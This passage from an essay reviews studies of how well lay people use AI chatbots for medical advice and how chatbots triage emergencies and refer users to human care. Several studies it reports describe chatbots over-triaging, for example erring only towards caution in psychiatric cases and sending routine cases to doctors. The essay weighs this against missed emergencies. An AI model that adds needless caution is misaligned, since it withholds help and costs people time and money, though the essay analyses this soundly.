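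Defenders can answer that people also misjudge websites and relatives, and that the law lets adults make poor decisions about their own health, including refusing treatment that would save their lives. This is a good answer when the person knows the risk, but the court held in *Reyes* that nobody can accept a risk she has never heard of. A user cannot know how often a chatbot is wrong about drug interactions, while its developer can measure the error rate. Respect for the user's choice is therefore a reason to make developers publish their error rates. TechFreedom is open to requiring some disclosure of the limits of AI advice. The argument from adult choice also doesn't extend easily to teenagers such as Adam Raine.

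Another weakness of the access argument is that people without a doctor have nobody to correct a chatbot's mistake, whereas a regular doctor may catch it at the next appointment. Young adults are the most exposed to this risk. About 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and not followed up with a provider, roughly twice the share among older adults.

Whether such people are still better off depends on what they would have done without the chatbot. Suppose 100 people without a doctor have a symptom that needs urgent care, and 50 of them would go to hospital without consulting a chatbot. The chatbot tells 80 of the 100 to go and wrongly reassures the other 20, and everyone follows its advice. Thirty more people get care overall, but if the chatbot's mistakes fall evenly on those who would have gone anyway and those who wouldn't, ten people miss care they would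 otherwise have had. Defenders of the information view would point to the overall increase from 50 to 80, though any lawsuits would come from the ten people who were made worse off.

A chatbot company that stores its users' conversations could find many of the people who asked about Paxlovid and verapamil and send them a correction, whereas a publisher that finds a dangerous error in a medical guide can't trace everyone who read it. The comparison with books also leaves out this difference, and the information view doesn't oblige the company to send the correction.

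## Whether lay users can judge the advice themselves

The information view works only if readers can judge a chatbot's answer. The man taking verapamil would have to mention the drug, understand the reply well enough to act on it, and notice any errors. A prescriber or pharmacist would normally do most of that for him.

The other views also make assumptions about what users can do. A developer's warning protects users only if it changes their behaviour. The FDA is considering stricter treatment of functions that patients use, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer. Doctors' organisations want a clinician to stay responsible partly for the same reason. If lay users could judge medical advice well, the case for these safeguards would be much weaker.

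### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

The most direct test is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a University of Oxford study in which 1,298 UK adults read descriptions of a patient and said what they would do in that patient's place. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain.

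Three doctors wrote the scenarios and revised them until they agreed which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

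The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group completed 600 scenarios, at most two per person. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

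| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded a little under half the time. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all participants' choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing. People in every group tended to choose too little care.

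The Oxford team concludes in its summary that people are "better off" not using chatbots. That is fair for naming conditions, but the chatbots made no measurable difference to people's choice of the level of care, which matters more for a patient's safety.

The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% probably also exaggerates how much was lost when people used the models. The researchers counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked for every relevant condition probably names more, which gives it more chances to be right. On the question about the level of care, which allowed a single answer, the models alone beat their users by only about 12 points, and for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant.

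### Where the conversations broke down

The researchers checked which conditions the chatbot mentioned in each conversation. GPT-4o named a relevant one in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. The average was about 69%, compared with about 95% when the models were given the whole scenario instead of a person's description of it. Users included a relevant condition in their final answers less than 35% of the time, so the larger drop came after the chatbot had named one.

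Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out information the model needed, although seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One user given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Two people given the brain haemorrhage scenario each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache began, because a sudden start is a classic sign of a bleed, but few people without medical training would know how much that detail matters.

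The models also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In another conversation, a model gave part of a US phone number and recommended calling Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

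Users had trouble picking out the right condition even when it came up. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions in the users' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

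Some users did better. One person with the kidney stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misunderstood the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another held back a detail and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

Medical training may help people get more from the same kind of tool. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those using a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But the cases may explain part of the difference, because they involved specialist diseases. In one case, no student in the control group found the right diagnosis, so a model had more to add than it would for a common cold.

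Gezzer Ortega, a surgeon at Harvard Medical School, describes the Oxford result in UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* as a communication gap rather than a knowledge gap. That description fits the results for identifying conditions well. It fits the results for choosing the level of care less well, because the models chose the wrong level in 44% of cases even when they had all the facts.

The tests developers usually rely on did not predict these problems. The models sometimes scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions where their users scored under 20%. When the experiment was repeated with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and they mostly struggled with different scenarios than real people did. The FDA's proposed tests also begin with simulated cases, and the Oxford results suggest that the later confirmation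 should involve ordinary users.

### Old models and borrowed symptoms

The Oxford participants were well enough to complete an online survey, for which they were paid £2.25, and they were responding to someone else's symptoms. Someone who has just had the worst headache of their life is unlikely to forget that it started suddenly, but a reader can easily overlook that word in a page of details. However, real patients may be frightened or in pain, and may describe their symptoms less clearly. It is hard to know which effect is stronger. The scenarios also covered common conditions, which may have helped people who relied on their own knowledge.

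The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and much better models have since replaced all three. No comparable trial with a 2026 model seems to have appeared by December 2026, so nobody knows whether the gap between models and their users has closed. More medical knowledge alone would probably not close it. Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when given the whole scenario, yet its users did worse than the control group. Newer models could help by asking better questions and making clear which possibility matters most.

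### Letting the software ask the questions

Doctors learn to interview patients because patients often don't know what is relevant. By some estimates, doctors can make 75–80% of diagnoses from the patient's history alone. Chatbots could interview users in the same way, but many don't by default.

Researchers at Google built Wayfinding AI, a version of Gemini that asks users clarifying questions. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 33 people while they tried prototypes on their own health questions. Eight of the first ten preferred a version that asked questions for several turns before it answered, and one said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

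The second round of interviews went less well. The chatbot scattered its questions through long answers, and only one person in ten replied to them directly. Another participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then put the chatbot's questions in the main column and its best answer so far in a column beside it.

In one study, 130 people each used both Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order and without knowing which was which. Wayfinding AI asked a specific clarifying question in its first reply in 88% of conversations, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their situation, but they had no clear preference for which to use next time. The researchers measured satisfaction, not whether the answers were correct.

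A larger Google study measured accuracy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) recruited 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each user to one of five chatbots, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information, using either a doctor's standard list of questions or questions of their own.

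Of these users, 1,228 reported a diagnosis from a health-care provider. Clinicians reviewed 517 of their conversations and counted the chatbot as right if the reported diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Those that asked the standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbots also outperformed clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions.

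This is good evidence that software can collect the facts that users leave out. It applies to people with real symptoms, whom the Oxford study could not test. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the user decided to do. Participants in the Oxford study chose poorly from an average of about two suggestions, and choosing from five could be harder. The results also depend on users reporting their diagnoses correctly, and leave out everyone who never saw a doctor.

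### Noticing a wrong answer

The man who asked about Paxlovid and verapamil needed to recognise that the answer was false. An interview would not have helped him, because he had already named both drugs.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people can judge medical advice from AI. They took 150 questions and doctors' answers from HealthTap, a website where patients ask doctors questions, and had GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classed 56% of them as high accuracy and the rest as low accuracy. They chose 30 answers of each kind and 30 by doctors for three online experiments with about 100 people each, in which every participant read ten answers.

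In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, which is close to chance. They rated their confidence at around 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, people judged the answers without being told who had written them.

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
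|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness, out of 5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice, out of 5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Patients who can tell good advice from bad have little need to know whether it came from an AI or a doctor. Participants rated inaccurate AI answers valid almost as often as accurate ones, and they were about equally willing to follow either. In the third experiment, which added source labels, attributing the answers to a doctor increased trust in the accurate AI answers but not in the inaccurate ones, so participants may have had some sense of the difference.

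The study's accuracy ratings are weaker evidence than its title suggests. The four physicians who rated the AI's answers knew that an AI had written them. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. An answer could also count as low accuracy because most of the physicians rated it "maybe". Some of the answers that participants supposedly trusted too much may therefore have been reasonable.

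The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Zada and colleagues in which experts and non-experts judged 94 ChatGPT answers to questions with missing information. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers.

People without medical knowledge seem to judge advice partly by whether it fits what they already believe. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults advice attributed to a nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room for chest discomfort. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely in that patient. Participants found the expected advice more credible, especially about chest pain. Whether the advice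 was expected mattered about as much as whether it was attributed to a nurse or an AI, and sometimes more.

This habit is fairly safe for chest pain, since it makes people suspicious of advice to stay at home. It would not help with Paxlovid, because few people have reason to expect an antiviral to interfere with a blood pressure drug. Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse more competent, and the human nurse less competent, than other participants did. Scott Winters, who felt that doctors had dismissed him, may have been one of these people.

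Professionals also miss errors in AI advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 licensed physicians on skin cases without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have. Physicians are trained to question an answer about a rash, so if they can be misled, it is unreasonable to expect their patients to do better.

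### Beyond "AI can make mistakes"

ChatGPT and Gemini carry a short notice that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the short notice or one of four sets of cards about AI's risks. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. Some sets covered the risks of AI in general and others its risks in health, and half the sets also explained how language models produce such errors. All participants then read the same five health conversations with ChatGPT.

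The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. Cards about health risks lowered it more than general ones, but explaining how the models work made no clear difference. After seeing the cards, people also leaned more towards ordinary search engines for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

The researchers had hoped that the cards would also make people more confident about when to rely on AI. Confidence stayed about the same, at 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. Many participants wrote that they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. Some rejected the examples because their own chatbot gave better answers, and one mentioned paying $20 a month for it.

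Steady confidence isn't necessarily a failure. Among people who saw only the short notice, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought these people closer to the better-informed participants, which may be an improvement. But the researchers measured attitudes immediately after a single exposure and did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

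Lower trust helps only if people become more suspicious of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and a warning makes users reject a fifth of all answers, whether right or wrong. They avoid 2 wrong answers but lose 18 right ones. The man with verapamil cannot learn from a general warning, however well written, that his answer is one of the 10 wrong ones.

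### Dividing the work, and a trial to test it

Applying medical facts to an individual patient looks like the easiest part of the professional's job to move to software. A chatbot can ask how a headache started and read a list of medicines if the patient shares his records. But it relies on the patient to answer honestly, and it can't press on his abdomen to find out where it hurts.

The chatbot could also take over part of the work of explaining the answer. It could begin with one recommended level of care and the reason for it, instead of leaving the user to choose among several possible conditions. This would probably have helped many of the people in Oxford. It would also make the chatbot's mistakes more dangerous, because a user who follows a clear recommendation will also follow a wrong one. How firmly current models word their recommendations should therefore depend on how often they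 choose the wrong level of care.

Patients will usually know when a chatbot is wrong about what they feel, take or want. The person with the kidney stone scenario, for example, noticed that the chatbot had got the symptoms wrong. But patients are poorly placed to notice a false claim about medicine, so someone or something else has to catch those errors. For drug interactions, this could be separate software that checks each answer against a database, much as a pharmacy's system does. The decision to go to hospital stays with the patient, as it does when a doctor gives the advice.

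A trial could test this division of work. Researchers would recruit people with new symptoms and randomly assign them to their usual sources, an ordinary 2026 chatbot, or a chatbot that interviews them before recommending one level of care. Each person would record what they planned to do. A clinician would then examine them promptly, so that nobody stayed at home with a dangerous condition, and judge what care they had needed. The researchers would also record the chatbot's recommendation, to separate its mistakes from the user's.

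By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 390 people in each group, or about 1,200 in total, to detect a rise from 44% to 54% in the share who choose the right level of care. That is slightly fewer people than in the Oxford study. A trial that counts deaths or serious injuries would need far more people, but it would show more about whether patients end up healthier.

Giving false answers to people who are ill would be unethical, so the researchers would need a second experiment with scripted cases to test whether users notice errors. Participants would read a mix of right and wrong answers that experts had classified without knowing the source, and would learn afterwards which were which. The researchers would measure how much more often participants rejected the wrong answers than the right ones, with and without each kind of warning. If the difference is small, developers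 and regulators should not count a user's freedom to reject an answer as a safeguard.

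## Whether the system sends people to human care when it should

A user may describe her symptoms well and understand the answer, but still need an examination, a blood test or an ambulance. To escalate to a professional or an emergency service, the system has to recognise the danger, tell her plainly what to do and how soon, connect her to someone who can help, and find out whether she reached them. Most research on chatbots covers the first two of these steps, because researchers can score them from text alone.

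### What a nurse on the telephone does

Health services have been directing people to care over the telephone for decades. Suppose a man with asthma rings a nurse advice line at night because he has used his inhaler four times and is still wheezing. The nurse takes his location and a number to ring back if the line drops. She asks about the most dangerous possibilities first, usually following a written protocol, and the first "yes" determines how soon he needs care. She can also hear whether he can finish a sentence without stopping for breath.

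If a caller needs an ambulance, the triage nurse tells him so at once, and many services can transfer the call or keep him on the line. If he needs to see someone that day, she asks whether he can get there, has him repeat the plan, and tells him which changes mean he should call 911. Some services call back a few hours later. When a doctor in Chicago sees a patient in rural Texas by video, dialing 911 reaches Chicago's dispatchers, so telehealth guidelines tell doctors to confirm the patient's location at the start and have the direct number for emergency services there.

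Telephone and video medical services are fairly safe, but estimates of their safety depend on how it is measured. In a 2011 review of telephone triage outside office hours, Linda Huibers and colleagues found that it was safe in 97% of all contacts and 89% of urgent ones. In ten studies where actors rang and described dangerous symptoms, staff handled only 46% of the calls safely. In a British trial of about 14,500 calls, published in 1998, nurses dealt with half of their calls without a doctor, and deaths within a week did not increase. In a 2016 study, actors made 599 visits to eight US companies that offer doctors by video or telephone, and the doctors named the right diagnosis in about 77%. The actors described everyday complaints such as sore throats, so the result is weak evidence about emergencies.

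Even when the advice comes from a nurse, many callers don't follow it. A 2012 analysis by Rebecca Purc-Stephenson and Christy Thrasher found that only about 62% did, and that some remembered advice that differed from what the nurse had recorded.

### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

The first independent test of ChatGPT Health appeared in February 2026, less than seven weeks after the service's launch. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added test results or examination findings. They ran all 60 cases under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to care, and whether someone played down or exaggerated the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

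Three doctors had already decided the right level of care. In half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single right answer:

| Right level of care | Responses | Correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | A routine appointment |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | Few errors |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | A neighbouring level |
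| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | A doctor within 24–48 hours |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, rating them as less urgent than they were, and over-triaged 65% of the cases that needed only home care. The 52% figure comes from 64 responses about just two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Many news reports gave the figure without explaining this. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses. In one of the answers, the system described raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing but still advised waiting for an appointment.

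The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right, so across both sets it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), one of the journal's referees raised the narrow range of emergencies and added that the 16 variations seldom changed the answer, so the system had not really faced 960 separate tests.

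The over-triage figure is also less alarming than it sounds. ChatGPT Health sent none of the home-care patients to an emergency department. One of them had a slight fever and had had a sore throat for three days. When he had a negative strep test, the system always advised him to stay at home. Without the test, it usually told him to see a doctor, as a nurse on the telephone might well have done.

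Remarks from friends and family affected the recommendations only in cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable. In those cases, a comment such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. About half of all changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of those that followed a remark stayed within the acceptable range. The effect may be larger in a real conversation, where the user can keep playing the symptoms down.

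The results on suicide are the most troubling because the crisis alert was unreliable. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to 988, the US crisis line. One message came from a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests, such as a thyroid test, which do not make suicide less likely. Across 14 versions of seven such patients, the banner appeared for only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had. The written answers still told the 27-year-old to see a professional within 24–48 hours, which the doctors considered acceptable.

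### The same cases in other formats

Ramaswamy's team had made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, rely only on the message and ask no questions. The first version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, March 2026) tested how much this format affected the score by giving five models 17 new scenarios. The models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when patients wrote naturally and the models could answer in prose. On one asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in every prose answer but in at most 6 of 25 answers when they had to pick a letter.

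The researchers then repeated the test with the original 60 cases and six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the advantage of natural conversation disappeared.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged, four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
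| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Two language models sorted the prose answers into the four levels, and they scored advice to be seen the same day as "within 24–48 hours". Every prose answer that counted as a miss was same-day advice scored this way. The diabetic patient without test results, for example, was typically told to check his glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not take them. A doctor who reviewed two of these answers judged both safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation rescues the models. They also acknowledge that they tested models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, because it was not available in their region.

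The 52% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because it depends too heavily on two patients and on the form of the answer. The asthma finding is still partly supported. The six models seldom sent the patient without test results to the emergency department in any format, although the reviewing doctor doubted that sending the patient there was the only reasonable answer. The finding that the crisis banner is erratic is unaffected, because the banner belongs to the product, which the second team did not test.

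The prose answers also leave the patient to decide which condition applies when a plan has several, a weakness the scores do not show. In the Oxford experiment, users often chose poorly even after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition.

### Whether chatbots ask before they advise

OpenAI made a similar objection to the test. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". A spokesperson said in Medical Economics that the company had built the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it. That limit ended in July 2026, when the company opened the service to US adults. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

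The argument about follow-up questions assumes that the chatbot asks them. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) showed 11 models a patient's messages in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models did so 19% of the time, or 33.5% when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. More often, they recommended an ordinary appointment without asking. With that instruction, they chose the right response 73.9% of the time once they had all the patient's information, compared with 58.4% across all stages, although the mix of cases differed. By contrast, *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that details that emerged after the patient's opening complaint did not improve the urgency ratings of the models tested.

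In May 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do. It first advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed more than a dozen reasons to call 911, and asked its questions last. All of this is sensible, but a dizzy person may not read to the end, and a nurse would have asked the questions first. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the family doctor Kenny Lin concluded that chatbots need to get much better at this.

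OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals than older models, and that it outperformed doctors who wrote answers with unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI did not publish how often the model misses an emergency. In CARE-Bench, the standard GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 5 of the 51 cases that needed it, even with the added instruction.

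### Psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer missed emergencies than the test of ChatGPT Health did. The researchers gave each chatbot 112 psychiatric cases, from routine worries to immediate danger. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by advising assessment within 24–48 hours. Their other 763 errors were all too cautious. They did worst on cases that needed an appointment within a week, getting 19.6% right. Clinicians also found the cases difficult, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

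The chatbots had an easier task than they would in practice. Each received one message, typically more than 560 words long, that contained every relevant fact, and few people in a crisis write like that. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

The study also casts doubt on the confidence threshold that many US prescribers wanted for referring cases. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 that missed an emergency, so a threshold based on reported confidence would have caught none of those errors.

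A chatbot can also recognise a crisis and still give too little help. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on conversations about distress. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step clinicians had specified, such as naming the right crisis service. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) found that companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, referred users with suicidal thoughts to crisis help in 5.4% of cases, compared with 82.9% for general chatbots.

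The newest models still have these problems. In November, *SAFE-Teen* (2026) reported on 18 chatbots in mental health conversations with teenagers. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26.5% of the checks on acute harm and safeguarding, but only 10.5% when its instructions took account of teenage users. The same change made little difference to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which failed 51.8% of the checks without it and 48.5% with it.

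### A threshold that someone has to choose

The tendency to miss few emergencies but send too many people to care depends partly on how likely an emergency must seem before the system recommends care. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the ChatGPT Health cases to separate this threshold from medical ability. They asked several models how likely each patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

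ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies and sent about 10% of the other cases to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro caught 94–100%, with false alarms in 12–28% of the other cases. These figures rest on the same two emergency patients, so they are no more general than ChatGPT Health's 52% miss rate. But all the models ranked the cases well, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health at the time. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, each model assigns the emergency the higher probability at least 95% of the time.

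The system also needs a threshold for how likely an emergency must be before it sends someone to care. That threshold should be 1 in 2 if missing an emergency is as bad as a needless trip, and 1 in 11 if it is ten times as bad. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in false alarms. The threshold does not fully explain missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would predict at the same rate of false alarms.

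An example with invented figures shows what the choice involves. Of 10,000 people who describe symptoms to a chatbot, 200 have an emergency. The developer can set either of two thresholds:

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught | 180 (90%) | 196 (98%) |
| Emergencies missed | 20 | 4 |
| People sent needlessly | 980 (10% of 9,800) | 2,940 (30% of 9,800) |
| Share of those sent who had an emergency | 16% | 6% |

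The lower threshold catches 16 more emergencies and sends 1,960 more people to emergency departments needlessly, or about 122 for each additional emergency. It is the better choice only for someone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about 122 times as bad as a needless trip. If each trip cost $1,000, catching one more emergency would cost about $122,500. That might be worth paying to save a life, but most missed emergencies are not fatal. Needless trips can also harm other patients by crowding emergency departments, and people who keep getting false alarms may start to ignore them.

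Medical facts don't determine which threshold is right. A developer worried about lawsuits will prefer the lower one, an insurer that pays for emergency visits will prefer the higher one, and a parent with a sick child might disagree with both. At present, developers make the choice by default when they train and configure their models, and Yamin's team found that the resulting thresholds varied widely. In Utah, where doctors judged about a third of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious, the state can at least see the figures and object if the company changes the threshold. Regulators could require other developers to publish the rates they aim for and name the person who approved them.

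### Getting from a warning to a person

The simplest design is a hard stop that ends the ordinary conversation. A user who mentions crushing chest pain would see only an instruction to call an ambulance. Hard stops are easy to test, and nothing else in the conversation can override them. But rules can make triage worse. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) compared two triage tools on 10,030 emergency department records. One was a language model with plain instructions, and the other had added rules. The tool with rules under-triaged 29.8% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the tool without them. Its urgency ratings never varied when the researchers repeated the same case, so a consistent tool can still be unsafe. A rule that can only raise the urgency of the advice would avoid some of this danger.

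A live transfer to a nurse would do more, because it would reduce both missed emergencies and needless trips. Suppose the chatbot in the example uses the lower threshold but passes all 3,136 people it flags to a nurse, who recognises 95% of the emergencies among them and reassures 80% of the rest. In total, about 14 emergencies are missed and 588 people make a needless trip, both fewer than with the higher threshold alone. The obstacle is the nursing time, which comes to about 520 hours for every 10,000 users at ten minutes a call. If a fifth of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users described symptoms, and the chatbot flagged the same share of them as in the example, the service would need about 78,000 full-time nurses.

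OpenAI's July announcement describes no transfer of this kind. A cheaper service could transfer only the most dangerous cases and give the nurse a summary to save time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests whether a chatbot leaves a record usable in supervised care. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) accepts much less, counting a reply as a referral even if it only mentions that a crisis line exists.

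A chatbot company could also sell the visit, as Doctronic does for $39. This can help at night, when the alternative may be an emergency department or nothing. But the company earns money whenever its chatbot persuades someone to book. In the example, if everyone sent needlessly bought a $39 visit, the lower threshold would bring in about $76,000 more for every 10,000 users. The chatbot might also offer a video visit to someone who should go straight to hospital. US law bars doctors from referring Medicare patients for certain services in which they have a financial interest, but it would not normally cover a chatbot that suggests a visit for cash. At a minimum, the company should list free and unaffiliated services beside its own, and should never offer its own visit in place of an ambulance. A company that earns money from subscriptions has the opposite incentive, to keep users talking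 to the chatbot.

Contacting a relative or the emergency services can help someone who is unable or unwilling to act. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Alerts about adults would intrude more on privacy, and people may stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. The relative contacted may also be the cause of the danger. At the lower threshold in the example, 94 of every 100 alerts would be false, so contacting a third party needs a much higher threshold than advising the user to seek care. It would also be wise to have a person review each case first and to let adults choose their contact in advance.

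A follow-up message costs little to send and is the only one of these designs that addresses the last step directly. There is some evidence that such messages help in mental health. Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom reported in 2001 that, among people who had left hospital after a depressive or suicidal crisis and had refused or dropped out of further treatment, those who received short, undemanding letters had a lower suicide rate over the first two years than those who did not. Later trials of similar contact have had mixed results. For a physical emergency, the message would have to come within minutes. A user who does not reply may be in hospital, asleep or unconscious, so someone must decide beforehand when silence should lead to a telephone call.

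### When there is no doctor nearby

About 70% of ChatGPT's health conversations take place outside clinic hours, according to Digital Health Insights, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. These users may be unable to follow advice to see a doctor that day.

Sending patients to care too late or needlessly does more harm when they live far away. A man with worsening asthma three hours from a hospital should leave sooner than one who lives across the road, because he can't wait for clear signs of danger. A woman with a mild rash loses a day's work if she makes the same journey needlessly. The right threshold therefore depends on how quickly the condition could get worse as well as on how likely it is to be serious. In the test of ChatGPT Health, mentioning problems with transport, insurance or work made no significant difference to the recommended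 urgency. That is reassuring in one way, since the system did not play down an illness because the patient was poor. But its answers had to end in one of four letters, so the test could not show whether it would have helped the patient find a way to get to care.

Referring such a patient to human care is more useful when it includes practical facts. In the US, hospitals with emergency departments must examine and stabilise anyone who arrives, whether or not they can pay, though they can bill them afterwards. An uninsured person may stay at home because nobody has told him this. A chatbot could also look up which clinic is open, whether an ambulance serves the area and how long it usually takes, and then tell the patient which symptoms mean he should leave at once.

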